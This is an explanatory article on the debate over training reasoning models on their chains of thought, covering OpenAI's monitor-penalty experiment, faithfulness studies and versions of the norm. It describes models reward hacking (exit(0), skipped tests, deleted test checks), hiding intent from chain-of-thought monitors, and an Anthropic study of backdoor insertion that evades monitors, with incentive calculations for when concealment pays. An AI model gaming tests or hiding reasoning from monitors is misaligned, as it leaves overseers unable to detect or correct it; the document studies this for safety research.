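# Training on chains of thought: the "most forbidden technique" debate

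## Reasoning traces and how training acts on them

In AI safety, the "most forbidden technique" debate is about whether developers should train a language model on the text it writes while it reasons. Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers read those steps to catch cheating, deception and other misbehaviour. Under a norm that took shape in 2025, developers should never reward or punish the steps. Supporters of the norm fear that such training hides misbehaviour without stopping it, as happened when OpenAI penalised a model's "bad thoughts" in an experiment that year. Critics have variously called the norm too narrow or too broad, or said that it protects a signal that is fading anyway.

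### Traces and outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that models solve harder problems when the prompt asks them to work step by step. The intermediate text became known as a chain of thought (CoT). *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, points out that these early CoTs were ordinary output, under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else the model wrote, which limits how far a reader can trust them.

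A reasoning model has had further training, largely by reinforcement learning (RL), to write a long CoT before it answers or acts. The output is everything the model delivers outside this CoT, or reasoning trace: answers, code, and tool calls (commands that run a program or fetch a web page). Formatting marks the boundary between the two. For example, the template in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an unusually detailed account of training an early reasoning model, has the model put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. One network writes both parts with the same weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes), but the model uses the trace as scratch paper, while people and programs act on the output.

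R1-Zero, the first version of DeepSeek's R1 model, shows how much written reasoning can matter. DeepSeek rewarded it for correct answers and correct formatting and put no constraint on the content of the reasoning. Over training, its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew longer although length was not rewarded. The model also began to stop and recheck its work, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

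These traces are useful to developers because they often show what a model is about to do. Korbak and colleagues cite phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from models that went on to misbehave. A CoT monitor is a second model that reads traces and flags signs of misbehavior so a developer can block or review the action.

### How reinforcement learning changes a trace

RL is a loop of sampling, scoring and updating. The model receives a prompt and writes an episode, meaning a complete trace and output. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 episodes for each of 32 questions, so each update used 512 episodes. A grader then scores each episode. It may be a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests, or it may be another model that judges quality.

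The next step turns scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse an episode did than the others for the same prompt. DeepSeek subtracts the average score of the 16 episodes from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct and score 1, and the other 12 score 0. Each correct episode gets an advantage of about +1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update then changes the weights to make the tokens in the correct episodes more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such updates.

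The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the rule behind the update, known as the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $J(\theta)$ for its expected reward. $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $a_t$ after the text $s_t$, which includes the prompt and every earlier token. Its gradient, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the direction in which to move the weights to make that token more likely. $R$ is the score of the whole episode, usually replaced in practice by the advantage, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over sampled episodes. For every token the model wrote, the update moves the weights towards writing it again in proportion to the episode's score, or away from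 it if the score is negative.

The sum runs over all the tokens of the episode, so it splits into a part for the trace and a part for the output. If the grader sees only the prompt $x$ and the output $y$, the rule becomes:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, R(x,y) \left( \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{trace}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{output}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right) \right]$$

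The score depends only on the output, but it multiplies both sums, so RL updates trace tokens even when they are hidden from the grader. An appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), a paper on training with AI-written feedback, describes the same arrangement, in which the reward is zero until the response is complete and the loss still sums over every token. Algorithms used in practice add refinements, such as a cap on how far one update can move a probability, but keep this structure.

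The method does not identify which tokens contributed to the score, so a trace that contains a false step but arrives at the right answer is reinforced as much as a sound one. The method also reinforces reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading without doing the task. If a model writes in its trace that it will special-case the tests, does so, and passes, the update makes both the cheating code and the open plan to cheat more likely. Neural-network graders are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore kept them out of its mathematics and coding rewards, and it used preference-based graders for general questions only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL.

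### Ways training can reach a trace

DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, combined several rewards that differ in how much of the trace they take into account.

| Reward | What it scores | Use of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Final answer, or code run against tests | None |
| Format | Whether the reasoning sits inside its tags | Position only |
| Language consistency | Share of words in the target language | Computed on the trace |
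| Helpfulness | Final summary | None |
| Safety | Reasoning and summary together | Grader reads it |

The safety grader is a clear case of direct pressure, because the reward depends on the content of the trace. The language reward is a milder case. DeepSeek added it because R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese within a single trace, and accepted a slight loss in performance in exchange for more readable text. The company showed the helpfulness grader only the summary, however, to disturb the reasoning as little as possible. Some developers also use process reward models, which score a solution step by step, whereas outcome reward models judge only whether the final answer is right.

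A length penalty lowers the reward as the token count rises, regardless of what the tokens mean, so it encourages the model to leave out whatever it can. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) lists limits on reasoning length as one way RL could make traces less informative, and Korbak and colleagues worry that a penalty could lead a model to skip important steps.

Supervised training needs no grader. The developer supplies finished text, and the update raises the probability of each token in it. Before the first round of RL on R1, DeepSeek trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Later it had the model generate many candidate solutions, kept the best, and trained on them together with other material. This second set had about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The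 choice of examples shapes the trace much as a reward would, because the model learns to write like the traces the developer selected.

Rewards that depend only on the output can also have unintended effects on the trace, known as spillover. Korbak and colleagues suggest that training a model to give answers that look good to a grader may also make its reasoning look good, because many of the same weights produce both. They also describe a slower route that operates across training runs. If developers use a monitor to find reward hacks and then fix the affected training tasks, the hacks that survive will tend to be those that traces do not mention. OpenAI adds that a model may reach high-scoring answers more easily by avoiding lines of reasoning that tend to lead to bad answers.

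Many RL set-ups include a KL penalty to keep training stable, and this penalty may also affect whether traces match what the model does. It penalizes the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself, and it applies to the tokens of the trace as well as the rest of the output. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute compared two runs in which a model learned to reward hack. The traces matched what the model did in the run without the penalty, but not in the run with it. The researchers call the work preliminary, and two runs cannot establish a general effect.

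### Faithfulness and monitorability

A trace is faithful if it reports the real causes of the answer. The best-known test of faithfulness is an experiment that Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary on DeepLearning.AI's site, they gave two models multiple-choice questions, once plain and once with a hint pointing to a wrong option. The hints took six forms, including a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A and a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. When a model switched to the hinted option, the researchers assumed the hint had influenced it and had another model check whether the trace mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

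Both models date from early 2025, and results on others vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the design on 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) and found rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rates also depend on the classification method. In earlier work, Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword count in the 2026 study found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. A model can mention a hint without relying on it, so keyword counts are a rough measure, but the large gap suggests that someone who reads only the answers misses most of the cases where the trace mentions the hint.

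Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, dispute what hint tests measure. They argue that a missing hint may mean only that the trace is incomplete, because a network computes many things in parallel and any account in sentences must leave some out. They had small Llama and Gemma models write 128 traces per question, kept those that ended in the hinted answer, and used them to estimate the chance that at least one trace in a draw of up to 16 would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the figure for one Gemma model rose to nearly 90% as the draw got larger. With hints hidden in metadata or in a visual pattern, it hardly changed, so incompleteness explains only some of the omissions. One mention in 16 traces is also a lenient standard for monitoring a model in use, because the monitor normally gets a single trace.

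OpenAI defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour, and has built a numerical score on that definition. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) breaks part of monitorability down into legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output.

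A trace can be unfaithful but still monitorable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, gives a hypothetical example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model receives a clue that reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In its trace, it says it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The story about the dream is false, but a reader can still work out the clue from the arithmetic.

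### Necessary and habitual reasoning

How much a trace reveals depends partly on whether the model had to write it. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the necessity to think out loud from the propensity to do so. The necessity comes from the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and during that pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To run a late layer's result through the stack again, the model has to write a token and read it back in. A long enough chain of dependent steps must therefore go through the trace. Shorter computations can take place inside the network, so if the model writes them down, that reflects a propensity.

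Most of the hints in Anthropic's experiment required no written reasoning. METR retested three of the six types and found that the models it used could extract the answer from each without writing anything. It then built 131 clues of varying difficulty, some of them small puzzles, and attached them to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. Among 21,272 runs with clues that a model could not decipher without a CoT, METR found three in which the trace plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. A monitor that read the trace and the answer, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that did not. The monitor did almost as well on the easy clues, where traces were often unfaithful in the strict sense.

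METR had to use a rather unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may also have made them more likely to mention the clues. Copying an answer is also a mild stand-in for sabotage, and METR used only prompts, not training, to try to make the models hide their reasoning. The results are therefore good evidence that hard reasoning leaves visible signs in the trace under ordinary conditions, but weaker evidence about a model that has learned to conceal its reasoning.

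Training can affect the two kinds of reasoning differently. A model that writes out reasoning only from habit can stop without losing reward, provided it can do the same work internally. It can't drop reasoning it needs without failing the task, but the text may become harder to read, or may show a harmless part of the reasoning while the incriminating part stays inside the network. How much reasoning a model needs to write down depends on its no-CoT capability, meaning how hard a task it can do without writing any reasoning. OpenAI notes that larger models do more computation per token and so can reason more internally. Korbak and colleagues expect fewer tasks to require a written trace as no-CoT capability grows.

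## The OpenAI experiment that penalised bad thoughts

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described the experiment at the centre of the debate in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a second model to monitor a reasoning model's chains of thought during training, and it was good at catching reward hacks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, so that the reasoning model was penalised when the monitor flagged its chain of thought. The model trained with this penalty cheated less than one trained without it, but the monitor missed almost all the cheating that remained. OpenAI summarised the work in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) and advised other developers against putting strong pressure on their models' chains of thought.

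### Reward hacks in a frontier training run

The first half of the study concerns a model that OpenAI was still training, of the same class as o1 and o3-mini, its reasoning models of the time. For each task, OpenAI gave the model a partly written code repository and told it to make all the unit tests pass. A unit test is a short program that runs one piece of code and checks the result. The model alternated between writing out its reasoning and viewing or editing a file.

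The model found many ways to pass the tests without writing working code. The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes a task that called for a complicated function. The model wrote one that only returned "true", because the tests checked for nothing more. In another task, it built an empty imitation of pandas, a widely used data library, and replaced 19 project files with dummies until the tests passed.

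Two hacks spread to nearly all the training environments. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the commentary that gave the norm its popular name, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) identifies them as `exit(0)` and `raise SkipTest`. The first ends a program and reports that it finished without error, so a model that used it before the tests ran could get credit for tests that never happened. The second tells Python's testing software to skip a test, and a skipped test does not count as a failure. Each hack appears as a large spike in OpenAI's chart of the run. In each case, staff noticed the hack and fixed the bug that allowed it, and the hacking rate fell sharply.

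Baker and colleagues acknowledged that repairs based on what a monitor catches could favour the hacks it misses, but they expected this effect to be very slight and had seen no evidence of it.

### What the monitor gained from the trace

The researchers used GPT-4o, a general-purpose model without reasoning training, as the monitor and gave it a simple prompt. It was less capable than the model it monitored. For each episode, it read the trace, the intermediate actions and the final output, and flagged attempts to subvert the tests.

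To find out how much the trace helped, the researchers compared this monitor with one that saw only actions, such as code edits and shell commands. OpenAI's chart shows that, over the run, the monitor with the trace caught nearly everything the action monitor caught, plus many hacks it missed. The company expects the gap to widen as models take on larger jobs. A reviewer may never find a bug planted in 10,000 lines of new code, but could easily spot it if the plan is written in the trace.

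Mowshowitz wondered why the action monitor did not do better on the two widespread hacks, since both leave a recognisable command in the code. The comparison is also limited because the chart covers only hacks that at least one monitor caught, so it ranks the monitors but does not show how many hacks escaped both.

In December 2025 OpenAI compared the two kinds of monitoring on 13 evaluations spanning 24 environments, which went beyond coding to include health questions, mathematics and tests of bias. Reading the trace was substantially more effective than reading actions and outputs in almost every setting. It worked less well on some tests, notably one of whether sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) is visible in the reasoning, where monitorability was very low.

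### How the verdict entered the reward

A developer with a good monitor has an obvious next step, which is to use it to train the hacking away. Baker and colleagues tried this by giving the model a lower reward whenever its trace triggered the monitor. In simplified form, the reward for an episode with trace $z$ and output $y$ was:

$$R(y,z) = R_{\text{tests}}(y) - \lambda\, m(z)$$

Here $R_{\text{tests}}(y)$ is the reward for passing the tests, $m(z)$ is 1 if the monitor flags the trace and 0 if it does not, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. The second term makes the reward depend directly on the trace.

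The monitor in this experiment read the trace alone. The researchers withheld the model's actions from it because they wanted to study the effect of pressure on the trace in isolation, although they noted that a developer would more naturally show the monitor everything. With the actions out of view, the formula gives four kinds of episode the following rewards, if a pass is worth 1:

| Episode | Reward for tests | Penalty | Total |
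|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hack that the trace reveals | 1 | λ | 1 − λ |
| Hack that the trace does not reveal | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Failed attempt, no hack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty separates open hacks from honest solutions, but a hack that leaves no sign in the trace earns as much as honest work.

Suppose that during training a model makes 16 attempts at one task, of which 2 are honest solutions, 10 are open hacks and 4 are failures. Without a penalty, DeepSeek's method gives the honest solutions and the hacks the same advantage, about +0.6, so the update reinforces five times as many hacks as honest solutions. With a penalty of 1 on the open hacks, each honest solution gets about +2.6 and everything else about −0.4, so training pushes strongly towards honest work.

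On a harder task, the model might produce no honest solutions. If 15 attempts are failures or open hacks and one is a hack that the trace does not reveal, that one attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and the others about −0.3. With the same penalty, training then reinforces only the hidden hack. OpenAI may have used a different algorithm, but any method that reinforces high-scoring episodes will treat an unflagged hack the same as an unflagged honest solution.

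*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem in set-ups like this to a conflict between the two parts of the reward. The tests reward the computation that produces a hack, while the monitor rewards text that does not mention one.

### What the penalty did over training

The researchers needed a way to count the hacks that the monitor missed. Mowshowitz describes their solution as a honeypot, a toy task with a simple exploit whose use is very easy to detect. This let them sort episodes into honest solutions, cheating that the monitor caught and cheating that it missed. They tracked each share through training for a model under the penalty and for a baseline model without it.

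At relatively low levels of optimisation, the penalty produced a more capable model that cheated no more than the baseline. Over the whole experiment, the penalised model cheated at a lower rate than the baseline and completed more tasks honestly. But it did learn to cheat, and by then the monitor found almost nothing to flag in its traces, whereas the baseline's cheating was still visible in its traces.

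Mowshowitz's explanation is that training first leads the model to give up the hack because this is an easier way to avoid the penalty than continuing it with a trace that gets past the monitor, which the model learns to do only under more pressure. He also points out that honest success eventually declined in both runs, since cheating was still the best way to earn reward.

Two traces that OpenAI published illustrate the difference. The baseline model's trace contains an open proposal to skip every test, and the model then makes that edit. The penalised model's trace reads like an ordinary attempt to diagnose a bug, but its edit removes the check from a failing test, which then passes whatever the code does.

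Baker and colleagues named this outcome obfuscated reward hacking. They describe the model as hiding its intent, which suggests a deliberate plan, but the results do not depend on one. Training makes unflagged, high-scoring episodes more likely, whether the model conceals a plan or stops writing one down. In either case, the trace no longer helps the monitor.

Without the honeypot, the experiment would have looked like a success, because the monitor stopped flagging cheating and the tests passed. The researchers warned that on realistic tasks, where it may be impossible to count cheating independently, they could not have told that the model was misaligned.

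The researchers also tried using the monitor only after training, to discard the attempts it flagged. This method, called rejection sampling, puts no pressure on the chain of thought because the verdicts never affect the model's weights. They reported mixed results when comparing it with training on the verdicts, and Mowshowitz judged that it did not help much. The researchers therefore found a reason not to train on the monitor's verdicts, but no equally good way to use them to reduce hacking.

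### The recommendation and the monitorability tax

OpenAI recommended "against applying strong optimization pressure directly to the CoTs of frontier reasoning models", to keep the traces unrestricted for monitoring. This advice covers only the most capable systems, and it doesn't address pressure that spills over to the CoT indirectly. It also leaves room for lighter direct pressure, which OpenAI said could make models both more capable and better aligned. Even then, the company urged extreme caution, because a developer would find it hard to tell when a model had begun to hide its intentions.

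The advice was also provisional. The researchers hoped that later work would find ways to train on traces without this drawback, and suggested supervising only part of a trace as one possible approach. In the meantime, they recognised that unrestricted traces may contain material a company does not want to show its users, so they proposed having a separate model summarise or clean up the trace for display, leaving the original unchanged.

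A developer who does not train on the trace gives up whatever improvement the penalty would have brought, but keeps a monitor that still works. Baker and colleagues called this loss a monitorability tax. OpenAI judged that the small gain in capability might not be worth the loss of monitoring. Nine months later, the company used the same term for a different tradeoff. A developer can replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer, which gives similar capability and more monitorable traces but takes more computation.

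Mowshowitz argues that companies should often accept such a tax out of self-interest, because customers would pay several times as much for AI that was even 10% more reliable on important tasks. He concedes that much of the benefit of safe AI goes to other people, which tempts each company to spend too little on it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, welcomed the recommendation but doubted that competing companies would follow it. He expected researchers to find that less readable forms of reasoning perform better, and most companies to adopt them for fear of falling behind.

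### How much the experiment establishes

The early improvement is the best argument against reading the result as a blanket prohibition. A developer who cared only about the total amount of cheating would prefer the penalised model, which cheated less. The argument for the baseline is that developers can act on cheating they can see. In the frontier run, staff used visible hacks to find and fix the bugs behind them, after which the hacking rate dropped. They could not have done this with hacks that no monitor flagged. That is a good reason to value visibility over a modest reduction in cheating, although it assumes that developers investigate what their monitors flag and can fix what they find.

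Stopping early would keep the improvement and avoid the damage, if developers could tell when to stop. They could on the honeypot, because they had an independent count of hacks. On ordinary tasks, fewer flags could mean either less cheating or better-hidden cheating. The experiment gave developers no threshold they could apply elsewhere. Four months later, Korbak and colleagues, with Baker as one of the senior authors, still listed which kinds of pressure are permissible, and how much, as an open question.

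A more serious objection is that the monitor did not see the model's actions. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a 2026 post in favour of cautious experiments with such training, Josh Levy argued that this made obfuscation the easiest path, because the model had to keep its intentions out of the trace but could still cheat in its actions. If the monitor had also read the actions, solving the task might have been easier than disguising the hack in both places. OpenAI concedes part of this. It notes that hacks like its published example, an edit that obviously stopped a test from checking anything, were possible only because the monitor did not see the actions.

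The objection is persuasive for simple hacks like this one. It is weaker for work so long or complicated that the actions reveal little. OpenAI expects trace monitoring to matter most for such work, but the experiment did not include any.

An Anthropic experiment, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, allows a comparison between pressure on outputs alone and pressure that also covers the trace. According to the same post, the researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert subtle backdoors (hidden weaknesses) into code while avoiding detection. When the only monitor read the finished code, the model's reasoning helped it devise more sophisticated backdoors. When the only monitor read both the trace and the code, the model still learned to get backdoors past it. When both monitors were used, reasoning no longer helped the model succeed without triggering the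 monitor that read the trace.

So showing a monitor the output as well as the trace does not by itself prevent evasion, contrary to a simple version of Levy's argument. But the comparison is imperfect, because Levy's argument assumes the model has an honest way to score well, and Anthropic's model had none, since Anthropic rewarded it for inserting backdoors. The model's failure to beat two monitors at once is encouraging, but this was a single model from early 2025, and a more capable one might beat both.

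*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* credits OpenAI with the proposal to penalise bad outputs while keeping the trace out of the reward. This would avoid direct pressure on the trace, but the paper reports that such training can still make traces less informative.

The hacks in the penalty experiment were also easy to carry out. Removing a check from a test takes one short edit, and a model can probably decide to make it without written reasoning. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, the baseline model wrote down its plan out of propensity rather than necessity, meaning that it tended to do so but didn't need to. The penalty removed that tendency. The result is therefore weaker evidence about misbehaviour that a model could not carry out without written reasoning.

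The evidence is also limited because it all comes from one developer, which trained its own models on coding tasks with flawed tests and penalised them with a single kind of monitor. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation group Apollo Research, thought the main lesson was about static monitors, which stay the same throughout training. Mowshowitz replied that a monitor that changes during training should lead to much the same result, but neither had data from this experiment to settle this. Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's training, although Wong and Engels (2026) later found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a small open model could also learn to evade accurate monitors.

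The experiment shows that penalising the trace can suppress the evidence of cheating more thoroughly than the cheating itself. Researchers still rely on it for that point. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), for instance, cites it as its example of harm from monitor pressure. It is less clear how often the same thing happens under other conditions. Kaufmann and colleagues found earlier studies inconsistent, with models learning to obfuscate their reasoning in some settings and continuing to write legible traces under pressure in others.

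## The rule, the argument for it and who has adopted it

In March 2025, OpenAI advised against putting strong, direct training pressure on the chains of thought of its most capable class of models. The same month, Zvi Mowshowitz turned this advice into a much broader rule, and others have since proposed weaker versions. Developers' commitments are mostly narrower than his rule, and outsiders have few ways to check whether they are kept.

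### Three versions of the rule

*The Most Forbidden Technique* tells developers to train a model only on its final output, X. They should not train on M, the method the model uses to produce X, or on T, the technique they use to analyse M and learn what the model is doing. Mowshowitz writes: "Never [M], never [T]." In a reasoning model, M includes the chain of thought. T may be a monitor that reads the chain of thought, or a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). Mowshowitz defines the forbidden technique as training an AI using interpretability techniques, which are methods for working out what happens inside a model, so his rule also covers tools that don't involve written reasoning.

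His reason is that developers rely on T to find out when a model is misbehaving. If they train on T, the model learns to defeat it, and they can no longer see the behaviour they most need to detect. The idea is older than reasoning models, and Mowshowitz's post quotes a 2022 passage on it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly favours more aligned thoughts and partly favours unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

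Taken literally, the rule is nearly impossible to follow. Mowshowitz himself says that a developer applies some of the forbidden pressure whenever information from a CoT monitor affects a model in any way. By that standard, OpenAI's staff applied it when they repaired training tasks after the monitor flagged a hack. Mowshowitz also quotes a joke by the researcher Davidad, which makes the point that blocking gradients from the CoT still leaves selection pressure. A developer can keep the CoT out of the reward but still apply this pressure by using CoTs to decide which tasks to fix or which version of a model to keep. OpenAI listed other indirect routes, including ratings from users who can see the CoT.

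Mowshowitz also calls the optimisation pressure from T precious and advises developers to use it wisely, which implies that they may use some of it. The most workable reading of his rule is a flat ban on rewards computed from T, plus a strong preference for keeping every other use small.

Daniel Kokotajlo points out that good behaviour in training is only a proxy for what developers care about, which is good behaviour in high-stakes use. He therefore sees no strong principled reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on the chain of thought. He would still require developers to reserve at least one test of what the model is really thinking, and never to train on that test or anything remotely similar. He thinks the chain of thought is the best candidate, but he is open to others and would prefer to have several.

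Such a test is called a held-out measure. The term comes from ordinary machine learning, where developers set aside some data before training and use it afterwards to check whether a model has learned the task or only the training examples.

Mowshowitz and Kokotajlo would disagree about a developer who has both a CoT monitor and a set of probes, and good evidence that the two fail in different ways. Mowshowitz forbids training on either, while Kokotajlo's condition permits training on one if the other is kept out of training. But the condition does not permit training against one CoT monitor and testing with another, because both read the same text. It is also hard to apply, because two measures can share blind spots, or training against one can degrade the other, and a developer may not know this in advance.

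In a 2025 position paper, Korbak and 40 colleagues, including Kokotajlo and Bowen Baker, ask developers to build evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that accompany new models) and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. They do not propose a ban on any practice. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). They also ask developers who deploy a model with an architecture that lacks readable reasoning to explain that choice in the system card.

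They also say a developer might be justified in giving up some monitorability if supervising the reasoning process dramatically improved alignment and made the trace only slightly less informative. They find it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision would bring large gains, and they warn that firm commitments to protect traces in their current form could hinder better safety methods.

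A developer who weighs monitorability against other benefits has to measure it and decide how much is enough. Korbak and colleagues list both as unsolved problems. They note that a monitor's accuracy does not settle whether it will prevent harm. A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful where the developer can easily have the model try again, while an accurate one may fail against a model that is trying to evade it. A ban doesn't require these estimates, and an engineer can check whether a grader receives the trace much more easily than anyone can work out the consequences of a given loss of monitorability. But a ban also rules out the favourable trade-off that the position paper describes, even if someone finds a good example of it.

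### The argument in five premises

The case for the rule rests on five premises:

1. The trace reveals things about a model's conduct that its actions do not.
2. A model can avoid a penalty on its trace either by changing what it does or by changing what it writes.
3. Changing what it writes is often easier.
4. Once the penalty has taken effect, the developer cannot tell from the trace which change occurred.
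5. Developers have no other source of evidence as good as the trace.

If all five are true, a developer who penalises bad reasoning may only hide the problem and have no way to tell that it remains.

Korbak and colleagues argue that the trace should reveal more than actions do because, when the reward depends only on the output, training shapes the trace only through its contribution to a good result, much as it shapes the network's activations. The trace may therefore contain information that the model learns to keep out of its outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. On this account, the trace is informative because nobody trains it to look good, so training it directly removes the reason for trusting it.

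This holds only where the model writes its reasoning down, which it may not do on tasks it can manage without a trace. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed that developers should probably not optimise against traces, but he worried that people saw this as a panacea. He argued that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can choose to leave its deception out of the trace whatever the developer does. Nora Ammann added that a model might work out from context that it is in training and therefore hide its plans. These objections show that the rule removes only one cause of obfuscation, but neither is a reason to train on the trace. Mowshowitz accepts that other causes remain, and he advises developers to assume that a capable enough model will not believe its reasoning is private.

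A model can almost certainly satisfy a penalty by changing only its words, because a monitor that reads the trace judges only words. Whether changing the words is easier than changing the conduct depends on the task. In OpenAI's experiment, the penalised model first cheated less and only later learned to cheat without alerting the monitor, so training does not always find concealment first. The premise that words are easier to change is more plausible as a claim about which option earns more reward once the model has tried both.

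Whether a developer can tell the two apart depends on what other evidence it has. OpenAI could because it had built a task with a hack that was easy to count. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, describes the danger for a developer without such a count in its critique *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A developer can accidentally put pressure on properties it meant to hold out in many ways, and the resulting evaluations can be badly misleading. Redwood considers this especially serious because developers expect to rely on measurements of capability and alignment to decide how to proceed, and possibly when to pause. A developer can compensate for a monitor it knows no longer works, but if it still trusts that monitor, it may approve a model that should have failed.

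The claim that nothing else is as good as the trace also bears on why the rule lets developers train on outputs at all. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a post defending research into interpretability-based training, points out that all training applies pressure to some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, it says, this is fine for behaviour and bad for the chain of thought, while few people bother with internals. Its author sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but not on internals, and considers the question empirical.

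A commenter on the post defended the distinction on causal grounds. A developer who trains against bad outputs can still check earlier stages, first the trace and then the activations that produced it. If a developer trains directly against the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, an obvious possibility is that the activations no longer reveal it, and there is no earlier stage to check. Training on the trace falls between these cases because it leaves the activations as a possible check, so the strength of the argument depends on how well anyone can read activations.

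The post itself gives reasons to doubt that they can do so well enough yet. Its author does not trust any existing lie detector for language models and considers Anthropic's use of interpretability in system cards experimental. In the comments, the author agrees that the trace is easy to read and clearly useful, and that nobody has shown the same for internals, apart from probes that detect misuse. This supports the last premise for now, but better interpretability tools would weaken it. They would weaken the case for an absolute ban more than the case for Kokotajlo's version, under which another tool would become the held-out measure.

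### When hiding pays

A small example shows how the penalty gives a model a reason to hide a hack, and when that reason is strong enough to matter. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a task's tests and loses 1 if the monitor flags its chain of thought. A hack always passes the tests. The monitor always flags a hack that the chain of thought reveals, flags a hidden one 10% of the time and never flags honest work.

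| Strategy | Chance of passing | Chance of a flag | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hack | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Hidden hack | 100% | 10% | 0.9 |
| Honest work on a hard task | 20% | 0% | 0.2 |
| Honest work on an easy task | 95% | 0% | 0.95 |

Concealed cheating earns more than four times as much as honest work on the hard task, but slightly less on the easy one. The two earn the same when honest work succeeds 90% of the time. The same penalty can therefore teach a model to be honest on tasks it finds easy and to conceal its cheating on tasks it finds hard.

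Hard tasks also tend to matter more in training. Under a method like DeepSeek's, if every attempt at a task earns the same score, the advantage is zero and the task produces no update. A model learns most from tasks it sometimes fails, and its honest success rate on many of these will be well below 90%.

Without the penalty, open and hidden hacks both earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favor concealment. But a hack still earns more than honest work on either task, so the rule doesn't stop reward hacking, and the developer has to remove the incentive to cheat in some other way.

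A developer could try to make the penalty work by improving the monitor or raising the stakes. Let $p$ be the honest success rate, $\lambda$ the penalty, $q$ the chance that the monitor flags a hidden hack and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags honest work. Honest work earns $p - \lambda f$ on average, and a hidden hack earns $1 - \lambda q$. Honest work pays better when

$$\lambda (q - f) > 1 - p$$

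On the hard task, with $p = 0.2$, no false alarms and a penalty of 1, the monitor would have to catch more than 80% of hidden hacks. If it still caught only 10%, the penalty would have to be greater than 8. If it also flagged 5% of honest work, the penalty would have to exceed 16, and honest work would then earn a negative reward on average. If it flagged honest work and hidden hacks equally often, no penalty would be large enough.

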